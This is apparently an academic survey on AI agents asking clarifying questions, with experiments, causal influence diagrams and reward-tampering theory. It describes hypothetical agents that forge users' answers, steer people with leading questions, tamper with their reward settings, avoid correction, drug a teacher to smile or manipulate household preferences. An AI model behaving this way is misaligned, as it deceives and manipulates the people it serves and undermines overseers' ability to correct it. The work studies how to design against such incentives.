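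The same experiment shows that an agent cannot always ask everything at the start. When Claude Opus 4.6 had only the description of a database task and could not look at the database, its recall fell from 61% to 11%. It could not ask about most of the gaps until it had done enough work to notice them. The robot that makes Alice's pie crust loses nothing by starting before it asks, but an agent that has to explore first may do work it cannot undo.

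More questions do not always help. *Asking What Matters* found that performance on software tasks often levelled off or fell as the number of questions grew, while the burden on the user kept rising. In *PersonaCUABench*, agents asked more often on tasks that they also failed when the request was complete, so simply comparing runs with and without questions would make asking look worse than it is. Within the same task, asking was associated with better results for four models and worse results for five. Agents often failed to meet an omitted requirement even after asking about it. On information tasks, they met it in 10 of 33 such cases, compared with 61% of the time when the original request stated it. On tasks that called for an action, they met it in 14 of 20 cases.

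### Changing the price and the reliability of an answer

An agent that weighs the benefits of asking a question against the drawbacks should ask less as the drawbacks grow. Pu and colleagues tested this on Claude Sonnet 4.5 by adding a note about the user to its instructions. They ran 300 trials per condition and measured progress as the average share of intermediate goals the model reached, which was 39.3% without asking.

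| What the note told the model about the user | Questions sent | Gain in progress from asking |
|---|---|---|
| No note | 186 | 23.3 points |
| Waiting in a live session to answer questions | 266 | 25.6 points |
| Working on other things but available | 241 | 23.8 points |
| Very busy, to be interrupted only to avoid a factual failure | 124 | 16.7 points |

The model asked the busy user less than half as many questions as the waiting user, and the questions it left out were less useful. The 124 questions it asked the busy user raised progress by 0.13 points each, while the additional 142 it asked the waiting user raised it by about 0.06 points each. The model also asked more when it needed the missing information. It asked 0.99 questions per try when the user was waiting and the information was essential, and 0.22 when the user was busy and the model could do without it.

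This pattern matches the theory's prediction, but the notes also contained instructions. The note about the waiting user ended with "Do not guess," so Claude Sonnet 4.5 may have been following instructions without weighing the benefits of asking against the drawbacks. A cleaner test would deduct a stated number of points for each question and let the model decide whether to ask. Users' instructions had a similar effect in *PersonaCUABench*. On action tasks, agents asked in 78% of cases when the user wanted to review the work first, mostly to confirm, and in 16% when the user told them to go ahead.

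Researchers have varied the reliability of the answers much less. Pu et al., Trinh et al. and Gulati et al. all designed their simulated users to answer relevant questions with the true missing information. The household robot should stop asking an informant who is right less than 71% of the time, but these experiments cannot show whether a language model would also stop asking an unreliable informant.

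Real people are less reliable than the simulated ones. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often answer without having an opinion, or form one on the spot from cues in the question. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual method of training an assistant on people's ratings.) In one analysis, when they removed the raters who contradicted themselves most, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. A model that has practised only on consistent simulated users has had no chance to learn how much to trust an inconsistent rater's answer.

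### What the training rewards

A common explanation for the low ask rates is that people rate one reply at a time. Laidlaw and colleagues make this argument, as does *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots* (2024). Raters who see only a single reply may prefer a complete answer, even a wrong one, to a question whose benefit would come later in the conversation.

For example, suppose a rater scores the household robot's first action by what the household has gained so far. Tidying straight away scores 5 on average, and asking scores 0 because the robot has not done any work yet. If the rater waits until the job is finished, asking scores 7. Training on the first kind of rating would produce a robot that never asks, even though the answer is worth 2 to the household.

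Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, tried the second kind of rating on language models that answer short factual questions. Their method has four steps:

1. For each question, they collect the different answers that human annotators gave, and treat each answer as what one simulated user wants.
2. The model proposes some direct answers and some clarifying questions.
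3. Each simulated user replies to the clarifying question, and the model then answers that user.
4. The training favours whichever first response ends with the most users getting the answer they wanted. In a tie, it favours the direct answer.

If half the users mean American football and half mean soccer, a direct answer satisfies half of them and a good question satisfies them all, so the question is preferred. If everybody means soccer, both satisfy everyone and the direct answer is preferred. Zhang and colleagues trained three small models this way. On a test set of 1,960 questions, the models scored 4–5% higher than the same models trained on ratings of single replies, on a measure that combines the share of a model's answers that are right with the share of expected answers it finds. A version that could also answer directly was 3% more accurate than existing methods at judging when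 to ask. The gains are modest, but they come from changing when replies are rated, which supports the explanation that had been offered only as speculation.

Other signals raise the ask rate directly. Li and colleagues found that instructions alone did not work, because models either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information, but that a signed bonus for asking about ambiguous requests did. Trinh and colleagues improved both the questions and the pass rate of a 32-billion-parameter model by training it on a reward based on their combined score. The improvement carried over between code repair and database queries, so the model had not merely learned which kinds of task call for a question.

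An assistant that asks often may still ask at the wrong times. *CLEAT* (2026) trained a model that asked questions about 85.6% of vague instructions. It correctly decided whether to ask 84% of the time across vague and complete instructions. Other methods that asked about as often differed considerably in how often they decided correctly.

Models that seldom ask aren't necessarily indifferent in the formal sense. An agent with compensation terms would not ask even if its designers rated whole conversations, but Zhang and colleagues' models did ask when the ratings covered the outcome.

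The kind of information a model asks about also matters. The robot with compensation terms would ask where the vacuum cleaner is, but not whether anybody wants it to tidy. Pu and colleagues sorted their tool-use tasks by what was missing. Letting Claude Opus 4.5 ask raised its success rate from 41% to 84% when the source of the data was missing, and from 42% to 73% when the goal was missing. An indifferent agent would have gained little or nothing from asking when the goal was missing.

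Frequent questions don't show that a model is a fact-based learner, either. A network that asks because questions earned reward in training may not assign probabilities to what the user wants, and its questions may not track the value of information in unfamiliar situations. More than half of the questions in *PersonaCUABench* concerned requirements the user had already stated. Some may have been sensible requests for confirmation, but an agent that had understood the request would have learned little from most of them.

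### Measuring asking and steering together

No published experiment appears to measure both how readily a trained assistant asks and whether it steers the answer. The closest is a gridworld experiment by Armstrong and colleagues, in which a simulated child visits or avoids a parent depending on what the parent will say, but its agents were simple learners on a twelve-square grid. The language-model experiments could not detect steering because their simulated users give the true answer however the model words the question, so a leading question scores the same as a neutral one.

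Work on steering seldom examines whether the agent needed to ask. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) uses customer-support agents whose company would rather give store credit than the refund the customer is owed. A language model judge reads each transcript and records whether the agent promoted the credit, told the customer that the refund was available, hid the credit's drawbacks or made a false statement. The judge may report only what is visible in the conversation and may not guess at the agent's intentions.

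The two kinds of experiment could be combined. Suppose a support agent does not know whether a customer wants a refund or a replacement, and it scores higher if the customer chooses the replacement. The tester would record what the customer really wants beforehand and hide it from the agent. The test would measure three things.

**Frequency and timing.** The tester counts how often the agent asks before it does anything irreversible, and how often it asks when the request already contains the answer. For cases where the agent doesn't ask, *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) distinguishes between agents that proceed after stating an assumption, which the customer can correct, and agents that show no sign of noticing the gap.

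When and how often an agent asks can also reveal steering if the agent has a hint about the answer. Suppose a question lowers the household robot's reward by 1. If a hint makes cooking 80% likely, a fact-based learner would cook without asking, and a perfect answer is worth 2 to it. If the hint makes tidying 80% likely, the answer is worth only 0.8. The fact-based learner therefore asks only when the hint points to cooking. An answer-defined learner that keeps an even mixture of goals until it hears an answer does the opposite, because asking is worth 0.2 to it when it expects to hear "cook" and 3.8 when it expects to hear "tidy".

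To check for leading questions, the tester puts the agent's question and a neutral one to customers with the same wishes and compares the answers. In the household example, suppose half the people want tidying and half want cooking. If 60% of those who want cooking agree to "You'd like me to tidy, wouldn't you?", the share who answer "tidy" rises from 50% to 80%. Clumsy wording could have the same effect, so the tester should also swap the scores for the refund and the replacement, so that the refund becomes the more rewarding choice. If the question now leans towards the refund, the agent is choosing its words to suit its score. If it still leans towards the replacement, the wording is probably a habit.

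**Forgery.** The agent gets access to the form on which the customer's choice is recorded, and can fill it in without asking. The tester sets the effort of asking slightly above the effort of forging, and checks whether the agent asks, forges or does neither. With a question that lowers the robot's reward by 0.1, the designs already described should behave as follows:

| Agent | If answers are always right | If answers are right 60% of the time | If it can forge the answer |
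|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-defined learner | Asks | Asks | Forges "tidy" |
| Agent with compensation terms | Does not ask | Does not ask | Neither asks nor forges |
| Fact-based learner with an accurate answer model | Asks | Does not ask | Asks if the answers are reliable |
| Model trained on ratings of its first reply | Does not ask | Does not ask | Forges if that improves the rating |

The agent with compensation terms and the model trained on first replies behave the same until forging becomes possible, and perhaps even then. Retraining both on the outcome of whole conversations would distinguish them, because only the model trained on first replies would start to ask people what they want.

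The simulated customers would have to give in to leading questions at a known rate, and nobody knows the right rate for real people. An experimenter can still control how the questions are worded. For *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), the researchers proposed several questions for comparing two paths and voted on which would best push people towards a particular way of judging. They picked "Which path reflects better decision-making?" to draw attention to the quality of the choices, and "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" to draw attention to the results so far.

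To test an agent with real people, researchers also need to know what those people wanted before the agent spoke to them. This is hard if, as Ghafouri and colleagues argue, many people have no settled wish until somebody asks. In the Minecraft study, players worked from a blueprint that the assistant could not see, so the researchers knew the goal exactly. A tester could similarly assign each participant a goal, pay them according to whether they achieve it, and measure how often the agent talks them out of it.

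## Checking a design for both incentives

Designers can check, without training an agent, whether its goal would give it a reason to steer people or no reason to ask them what they want. They can draw a diagram with arrows showing how the agent's acts, people's answers and the reward affect one another, and then trace the arrows.

### Drawing the diagram

A causal influence diagram has three kinds of node. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for its reward, and circles for everything else, such as what the household wants and what it says. A solid arrow from one node to another means the first can affect the second. A dotted arrow into a square means the agent knows the value of the node where the arrow starts when it makes that decision. The arrows never form a loop.

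The household robot's diagram needs five nodes: the household's wish, the robot's opening move (asking, forcing an answer or neither), the answer, the choice of job, and the reward. Solid arrows run from the wish and the opening move to the answer, and from the choice of job to the reward. A dotted arrow runs from the answer to the choice of job. The last arrow also runs to the reward. It starts at the wish in a fact-based learner, because the wish determines what the job is worth, and at the answer in an answer-defined learner.

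*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) proves which incentives a diagram allows when the agent makes a single decision. An agent can gain from knowing a variable only if the variable gives it information about the part of the reward that the decision affects. The test is to draw a dotted arrow from the variable to the decision and look for another unblocked route from the variable to the reward, which may run against the arrows. A route is blocked if the agent already knows a node along it, unless two arrows on the route meet head to head at that node. A route is also blocked where two arrows meet head to head, unless the agent knows the node where they meet or something that node affects.

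The fact-based robot's diagram has a route from the answer back to the wish and on to the reward, so the answer can be useful. If the robot has already read the household's wish in a note that is certain to be right, this knowledge blocks the route and the answer is useless.

An agent can gain by controlling a variable only if a path of arrows runs from its decision through that variable to the reward. Everitt, Carey and colleagues call this an instrumental control incentive. They have a separate test for variables that an agent would like to set but may be unable to reach. The household's wish is one of these. The fact-based robot would expect a reward of 10 instead of 7 if it could make the household want tidying, and it doesn't try only because no arrow runs from its acts to the wish.

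A robot that asks what people want and then works makes two decisions. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) use a rule for such cases in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. If every path from a variable to the reward passes through one of the agent's own later acts, the agent's only possible reason to influence the variable is to make it more informative.

These results give a procedure for checking a design:

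1. Draw the agent's decisions, people's wishes, their answers and the reward. Include people's state of mind if the agent can affect it.
2. Draw an arrow to the reward from whatever defines the agent's goal.
3. Look for an information path, which runs from the answer to a later act and on to the reward. Check that the answer carries news the agent lacks.
4. Look for a steering path, which runs from an act through the answer to the reward without passing through a later act.
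5. Wherever a path exists, calculate how much the agent could gain from it.

| Design | What defines the goal | Information path | Steering path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-defined learner | The answer | Yes | Yes |
| Unriggable learner that may toss a coin | The answer or the coin | Yes | Yes |
| Agent with compensation terms | The answer, plus a constant | Yes, but worth 0 | Yes, but worth 0 |
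| Fact-based learner | The wish | Yes | No |
| Counterfactual learner | What the default policy would have led to | Yes, if the default leaves something to learn | No |

The coin in the second row passes the unriggability test because it leaves the average conclusion unchanged, but the diagram shows that the agent can still influence the conclusion. Armstrong and colleagues draw the same distinction with their own graphs, in which an uninfluenceable process has no path from the agent's policy to its reward function.

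An information path does not guarantee that the agent will ask. The agent in Cake or Death has one, since hearing "cake" would change what it did next, but it avoids the question because the answer would also change its goal. If there is no steering path and the agent's model is right, Good's theorem applies, and the agent can't expect to do worse by asking a question that takes no time or resources.

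The third row shows why step 5 is necessary. The arrows are the same as for the answer-defined learner, but the constants cancel every gain. We can rule out an incentive if its path is missing, but if the path is present, we know only that some choice of numbers would create the incentive. The diagram also doesn't show which of two incentives is stronger.

The check also depends on someone drawing the arrows correctly. *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (2025) has language-model agents draw such a diagram before they act and revise it as they go, so that people can inspect their reasoning. But an agent that overlooks its effect on people will leave out the most important arrow. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) calls the whole method descriptive because it starts from a given graph, and proposes measuring whether an incentive changes an assistant's behaviour.

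### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues apply their rule to a small grid world in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants only diamonds. The agent's program contains a reward function with two settings, one for rocks and one for diamonds, and each can be +1 or −1. The settings initially reward rocks by mistake. If the agent steps on the user's square, the user corrects them. Two other squares each flip one setting whenever the agent stands on them. The agent can therefore accept correction, avoid it or change the settings itself.

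| Agent | How it scores its plans | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | By whatever the settings are at each moment | Sets both to +1 and collects rocks and diamonds |
| Protects its present reward function | By the present settings, foreseeing that new settings would change its later acts | Avoids the user and the two squares, and collects rocks |
| Ignores future changes | By the present settings, as if they would always govern its acts | Neither avoids the user nor touches the two squares, and collects diamonds |
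| Direct learner | By what the user really wants, with the correction as evidence | Goes to the user as soon as possible, then collects diamonds |
| Counterfactual learner | By the settings the user would have chosen under a safe default policy | Collects diamonds |

The direct learner is fact-based. It goes to the user because it knows the user's corrections are trustworthy, and it would learn nothing from a source it knew to be unreliable. The counterfactual learner's default policy is to go to the user and stay there. In the example, it has already learned how the user behaves, so it can predict the correction without visiting.

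The agent that ignores future changes also ends up with the right goal, but only because of the layout. The user stands directly below its starting square and a wall blocks the way to the right, so the short route to the rocks crosses the user's square. If the user stood one step off that route, the agent would have no reason to visit the user and would keep delivering rocks. It resembles the household robot with compensation terms, which changes its goal when told but never asks.

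Everitt, Hutter and colleagues make five claims about these agents' motives:

1. A standard agent may have a reason to tamper with its reward function.
2. An agent that protects its present reward function has no reason to influence it except to preserve it.
3. An agent that ignores future changes has no reason to influence its reward function at all.
4. A direct learner's only reason to influence the user's feedback is to make it more informative about what the user wants.
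5. A counterfactual learner's only reason to influence its reward function is to make it more informative about what the default policy would have led to.

Claims 2 and 5 depend on three assumptions. The reward function must be private, meaning that it affects the world only through what the agent does. It must reveal nothing about how the world works. It must score the state of the world, not the reward function in force at the time. Claim 3 depends only on the first and third assumptions. Claim 4 depends on the same three assumptions about the user's feedback.

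Each assumption can fail in ordinary life. If an agent's reward function is visible to others, the agent may change it to convince them that it will cooperate. If the user's reaction to a change would reveal something useful, an agent that normally protects its reward function may change it to see the reaction. In the household, suppose the children pick up their toys whenever a parent says "tidy". The feedback is then not private, because saying the word causes some of the tidying. Even a fact-based robot might provoke a parent into saying "tidy".

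Everitt, Hutter and colleagues regard claims 4 and 5 as weaker than claim 3, because those two claims can't rule out an incentive for the agent to get more information. The researchers usually welcome that incentive, since it makes the agent find out about its task. But they admit that it could lead an agent to interrogate the user forcefully, or to speed up its learning by other undesirable means.

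They also suggest combining two designs, so that the agent would learn what the user wants by an uninfluenceable process but ignore any future change to that process. It would ask questions, and if the learning went wrong, the user could replace the process with one that always returns the present reward function. The agent would have no reason to resist the replacement, but also no reason to point out that it was needed, so people would have to notice that themselves.

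### Why the two aims are compatible

In the table of rocks and diamonds, an agent with no wish to influence its goal does not seek correction, while a direct learner seeks it at once. An agent can care whether it learns without caring which way the learning goes, so it can have a reason to ask without being tempted to manipulate what it learns.

Armstrong's post *learning and manipulating learning* separates these by looking at the average and the variance of what the agent will conclude. Let $p$ be the robot's present probability that the household wants tidying, and $q$ its probability after it has acted and observed the result. The robot cannot push the learning in either direction if, whatever it does,

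$$E[q]=p.$$

Its reason to learn is the difference

$$E[M(q)]-M(p),$$

where $M$ is the most it can expect at each probability. Because $M$ is convex, this difference can be positive even when the average of $q$ stays at $p$. It depends on how far $q$ spreads out. The table measures the uncertainty that remains by the average of $q(1-q)$, which is the variance of a yes-or-no question.

| What the robot does | Average probability of tidying afterwards | Remaining uncertainty | What the robot expects |
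|---|---|---|---|
| Does not ask | 0.5 | 0.25 | 5 |
| Asks somebody who is right 80% of the time | 0.5 | 0.16 | 5.6 |
| Asks somebody who is always right | 0.5 | 0 | 7 |
| Forces "tidy", as an answer-defined learner | 1 | 0 | 10 |

The first three rows have the same average and differ only in what the robot finds out. An agent that ranks them 7, 5.6 and 5 has an incentive to learn and nothing to gain by pushing the answer towards "tidy". Designers could make it indifferent between these rows only by replacing the convex curve with a straight line, which removes the value of information. Compensation terms make the curve both straight and flat.

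So a robot that wants to learn can be indifferent to the direction of its learning, but not to whether it learns. The argument works only if $q$ is a belief about the household's wish. If a coin toss could set the robot's goal, the toss would give the same figures as a perfect answer.

A learning rule can seem reasonable and still break the condition on the average. In one of the post's examples, an AI has to learn from two guards, one truthful and one a liar, whether people prefer cake or death. Once it is 99% sure which guard is truthful, it accepts that guard's answer as the truth. Suppose it is 98% sure that the red guard is truthful, expects that guard to say "cake", and would find death easier to provide. It will avoid any evidence that would take it to 99%, or try to gain control of the red guard before it gets there. The threshold therefore lets the AI influence what it concludes.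 An agent that updated its belief a little with each piece of evidence would have no threshold to avoid.

### Ruling out bad ways of learning

An agent that passes both checks may still frighten people into giving true answers, because nothing in the diagram discourages this. The earlier remedy was to include the harm in the reward, which works only if designers can quantify that harm correctly.

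Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose a remedy for harms that are hard to price. They call part of the world delicate if designers can't easily say what it should be like and if deliberate interference could easily do damage. Somebody's political beliefs are an example. Designers choose a default action $\bar a$ and work out what the delicate part, $Z$, would be like after it. The agent then scores each action $a$ by

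$$E\big[U(a,Z_{\bar a})\big]$$

instead of $E[U(a,Z_a)]$, where $U$ is the total reward. It plans as if its action would leave the delicate part as the default would have left it. This cuts every path that runs from the action through $Z$ to the reward.

In one example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream. The long way is worth 1 and the short way is worth 10, but a person is blocking the short way. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. An agent that treats the person's position as delicate calculates as if the short way would still be blocked after the push, so it takes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, it takes the short way. Counterfactual learning is a special case of this method in which the delicate part is the reward function.

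The same cut could stop the household robot from interrogating people. Suppose interrogation gets more accurate answers only because it frightens them, and designers mark fear as delicate. The robot then predicts that people will be as calm under interrogation as they would be after the default, so it expects no better answers than a polite question would get. It still has a reason to ask politely, because the path from the question to the answer to the job doesn't go through fear.

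Designers must not mark the person's answer as delicate, because if the default is to do nothing, the robot would plan as if no question could produce an answer, and it would stop asking. They have to separate the pressure a question puts on the person from the person's reply, which is hard when the question itself is slightly stressful.

The cut that makes the robot ignore what it could gain by frightening people also makes it ignore the harm that fear does to them. If it questioned them ten times a day because each question seemed useful, its plans would not account for their growing distress. Farquhar and colleagues therefore require the delicate part to be stable, meaning that side effects are unlikely to damage it. They think this is plausible for political beliefs, which already withstand influence from many directions, but say that stability is hard to prove.

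In a simulation, a recommendation system earned a reward when users clicked, and users became more interested in whatever it showed them. Marking users' tastes as delicate slowed the change in their tastes with no meaningful loss of accuracy. But tastes drifted even when the system made random recommendations, so removing the incentive to change them could not stop the drift.

A learned predictor may also get around the cut. *Counterfactual control incentives* (Armstrong and Gorman, 2021) describes a game whose program matches new players against strong opponents carrying an expensive mace, so that the losers will buy one. The designers tell the program to predict sales as if players' opinions of the weapons had not changed. But players who face the mace also learn how to use it. The program's data include no player who learned about maces and kept the old opinion, so the data fit the theory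 that players buy maces because they know how to use them. If the program learns that theory, it will keep promoting the mace. The household robot could similarly attribute the accurate answers it gets by interrogating people to the length of the conversation.

The researchers who proposed the method agreed in a reply that an agent may still influence a variable even when it has no control incentive on it. They had renamed the concept an "instrumental" control incentive for that reason. Armstrong and Gorman thought the problem was more serious, because the agent can learn to behave exactly as if it were manipulating the variable on purpose.

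Some bad ways of learning what people want don't affect anyone's state of mind. A hidden microphone reveals a household's wishes without frightening anyone, as long as nobody finds it. Designers can rule out such methods by removing them from the agent's options, which the square in the diagram represents. A robot that may only ask neutral questions aloud will still ask them, because the information path is intact. It can't use the microphone however valuable the answer is, whereas a robot that only loses reward for spying will spy if the answer is valuable enough. But designers have to either think of the microphone beforehand or list everything the robot may do, which excludes any useful methods they leave out.

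Carroll and colleagues offer a general limit that needs no list. A policy is permissible only if every reward function the person might have rates it at least as highly as doing nothing. Suppose we judge the policy by each wish the household might have, assuming that wish is the true one, and an interrogation is worth −5 to the people who undergo it. For one day's work, a household that wants cooking would get 4 − 5 = −1, which is worse than having no robot, so the rule forbids the interrogation. For two days' work it would get 8 − 5 = 3, so the rule allows it. The rule keeps people from being worse off than they would be without the agent, but does little else to protect them. In other cases it is too strict, as in the example where an AI can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist and the only policy the rule allows is doing nothing.

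### A teacher drugged into smiling

Koen Holtman criticized uninfluenceability in a comment on Armstrong's post. A learning process might be certain from the start that the right reward function counts how often the agent's human teacher smiles. Nothing the agent does can change that conclusion, so the process is uninfluenceable. Yet the agent has a strong incentive to inject the teacher with a drug that causes smiling. Holtman concluded that the property does not live up to its name, and that this line of work was probably a dead end.

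The agent passes the first check because its acts can't affect its goal, which leaves it no steering path. It fails the second because it already knows its goal, so it has no information path and no reason to ask. But the objection also applies to an agent that does ask. Suppose the agent is unsure whether the teacher wants smiles or clean floors, asks, and truthfully learns that the teacher wants smiles. This agent passes both checks, but it would still use the drug to produce smiles.

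The harm comes from a path that neither check covers, which runs from the act through the teacher's mind and the smile to the reward. Holtman proposed adding constraints that separate the teacher's state of mind from the rest of the environment, and path-specific objectives require the same separation. If the teacher's mood were treated as delicate, an injection would score no better than leaving the teacher alone. A designer should therefore trace every path that runs through a person to the reward, including those that bypass the answer.

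An agent whose job is to cheer somebody up has to influence that person's mood, so cutting the path from its actions to the person's mood would stop it from telling a joke as well as from giving a drug. Designers would instead have to forbid the drug directly, or learn a reward function that distinguishes a smile at a joke from a smile produced by an injection.

Holtman added that if people's feedback clearly shapes the goal, a learner that assumes it doesn't has strange beliefs about its environment, which could make it unsafe or just wasteful. That assumption is weakest when the learner can change what people want.

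### When wishes change under influence

A fact-based learner's good behaviour depends on assuming that its acts cannot change the household's wish, so the causal diagram has no arrow from one to the other. Carroll and colleagues add that arrow. In their model, a person's reward function is part of the state of the world, so the AI's actions can change it.

Suppose the household wants cooking, and the robot knows it. If the robot spent the first day complaining about the mess, it would get no work done, but from then on the household would sincerely want tidying. Judged by what the household wants on each day, two days of cooking are worth 4 + 4 = 8, while complaining and then tidying is worth 0 + 10 = 10. A robot that maximises this total therefore complains. It never forges an answer, and on the second day the household really is pleased. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for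 cases with two possible reward functions and a change that can't be reversed. If the person would give higher average ratings after the change, an agent that maximises current ratings over a long enough period will bring the change about.

Scoring the robot by what the household wanted at the start is the obvious repair, but it leaves the robot no reason to ask again, because a second answer has no bearing on its goal. The robot cooks on both days, even if guests are coming on the second day and the household decides for itself that it wants the house tidy. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. Their example is a therapy chatbot that learns a client's preferences while the client endorses unhealthy habits of thought, and then keeps encouraging those habits.

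Scoring the agent by people's final wishes is worse, because it can then ignore what they thought beforehand. Carroll and colleagues compare this to how language models are usually trained, where people judge a reply after reading it. The model may score better by flattering the judge or hiding information.

Looking only a short way ahead helps prevent some kinds of influence. A robot that counts only today's reward won't spend today complaining to make tomorrow easier. Using the criterion from *Agent Incentives*, *MONA* (2025) proves that its short-sighted agent has a control incentive over the immediate result of its action, but not over anything later. However, a robot that counts only today's reward also has no reason to ask a question that would lower that reward by 3 and make up for the loss over a week. *MONA* adds an overseer's approval to the reward, so its agent would ask if the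 overseer approved of asking. Short-sightedness also doesn't prevent influence that raises reward immediately. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a recommender that looks one step ahead always chooses clickbait, because it doesn't count the trust it will lose.

Later work mostly rejects trying to prevent all influence on people's preferences. *Constructive Alignment* holds that such influence is "neither bad nor avoidable" and needs governing. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) argues against freezing people's values, because doing so may keep them from the experiences that often change values. It cites Pettigrew, who holds that a person whose values change should act on a weighted combination of their past, present and future values.

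Giving the household's later wishes a low enough weight removes the robot's incentive to complain. Let $w$ be the weight of the household's later wish for tidying, with the rest on its original wish for cooking. Over two days, complaining and then tidying is worth $10w$, against 8 for cooking, so the robot complains only if $w$ is above 80%. Over ten days, the values are $90w$ and 40, so the threshold falls to about 44%. It keeps falling with more days but never below 40%, so a robot with a weight of 40% or less never complains. If the weight is also above 2/7, or about 29%, the robot still tidies when the household decides for itself that it wants the house tidy for guests. But the safe range depends on what the jobs are worth. If tidying were worth 40, a robot with a weight of 30% would complain even with only two days.

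*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) instead distinguishes legitimate changes of preference, which an AI should follow, from illegitimate ones, which it might ignore. This would settle the robot's case if the robot could tell them apart, but the paper stresses that doing so requires knowing how the change came about. The robot can't learn that from the answer alone, because a household that expects guests and one worn down by complaints would both sincerely say "tidy".
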